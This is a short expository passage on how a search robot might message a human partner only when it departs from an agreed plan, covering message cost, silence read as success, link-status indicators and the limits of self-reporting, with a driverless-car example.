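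Once the partner knows the plan, the robot can message her only when it departs from it. If it departed four times an hour, she would spend 20 seconds of that hour reading messages, and each one would mean that something had changed. The experiment with the dry riverbed nearly tests this, but everyone who heard the robot's explanation also heard its routine updates. A group that heard only the explanation would show whether the updates were worth the attention they took.

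When the robot sends fewer messages, its partner will take silence as a sign that the search is going to plan. But the robot may have lost its radio link, so she needs a simple indicator that the link still works. The robot also has to judge what counts as a departure by what she expects, which may differ from the plan in its memory if she missed part of the briefing. And it can report only the problems it detects. A driverless car that fails to recognise a construction zone won't report it, so its supervisor would still need to look at the road from time to time.
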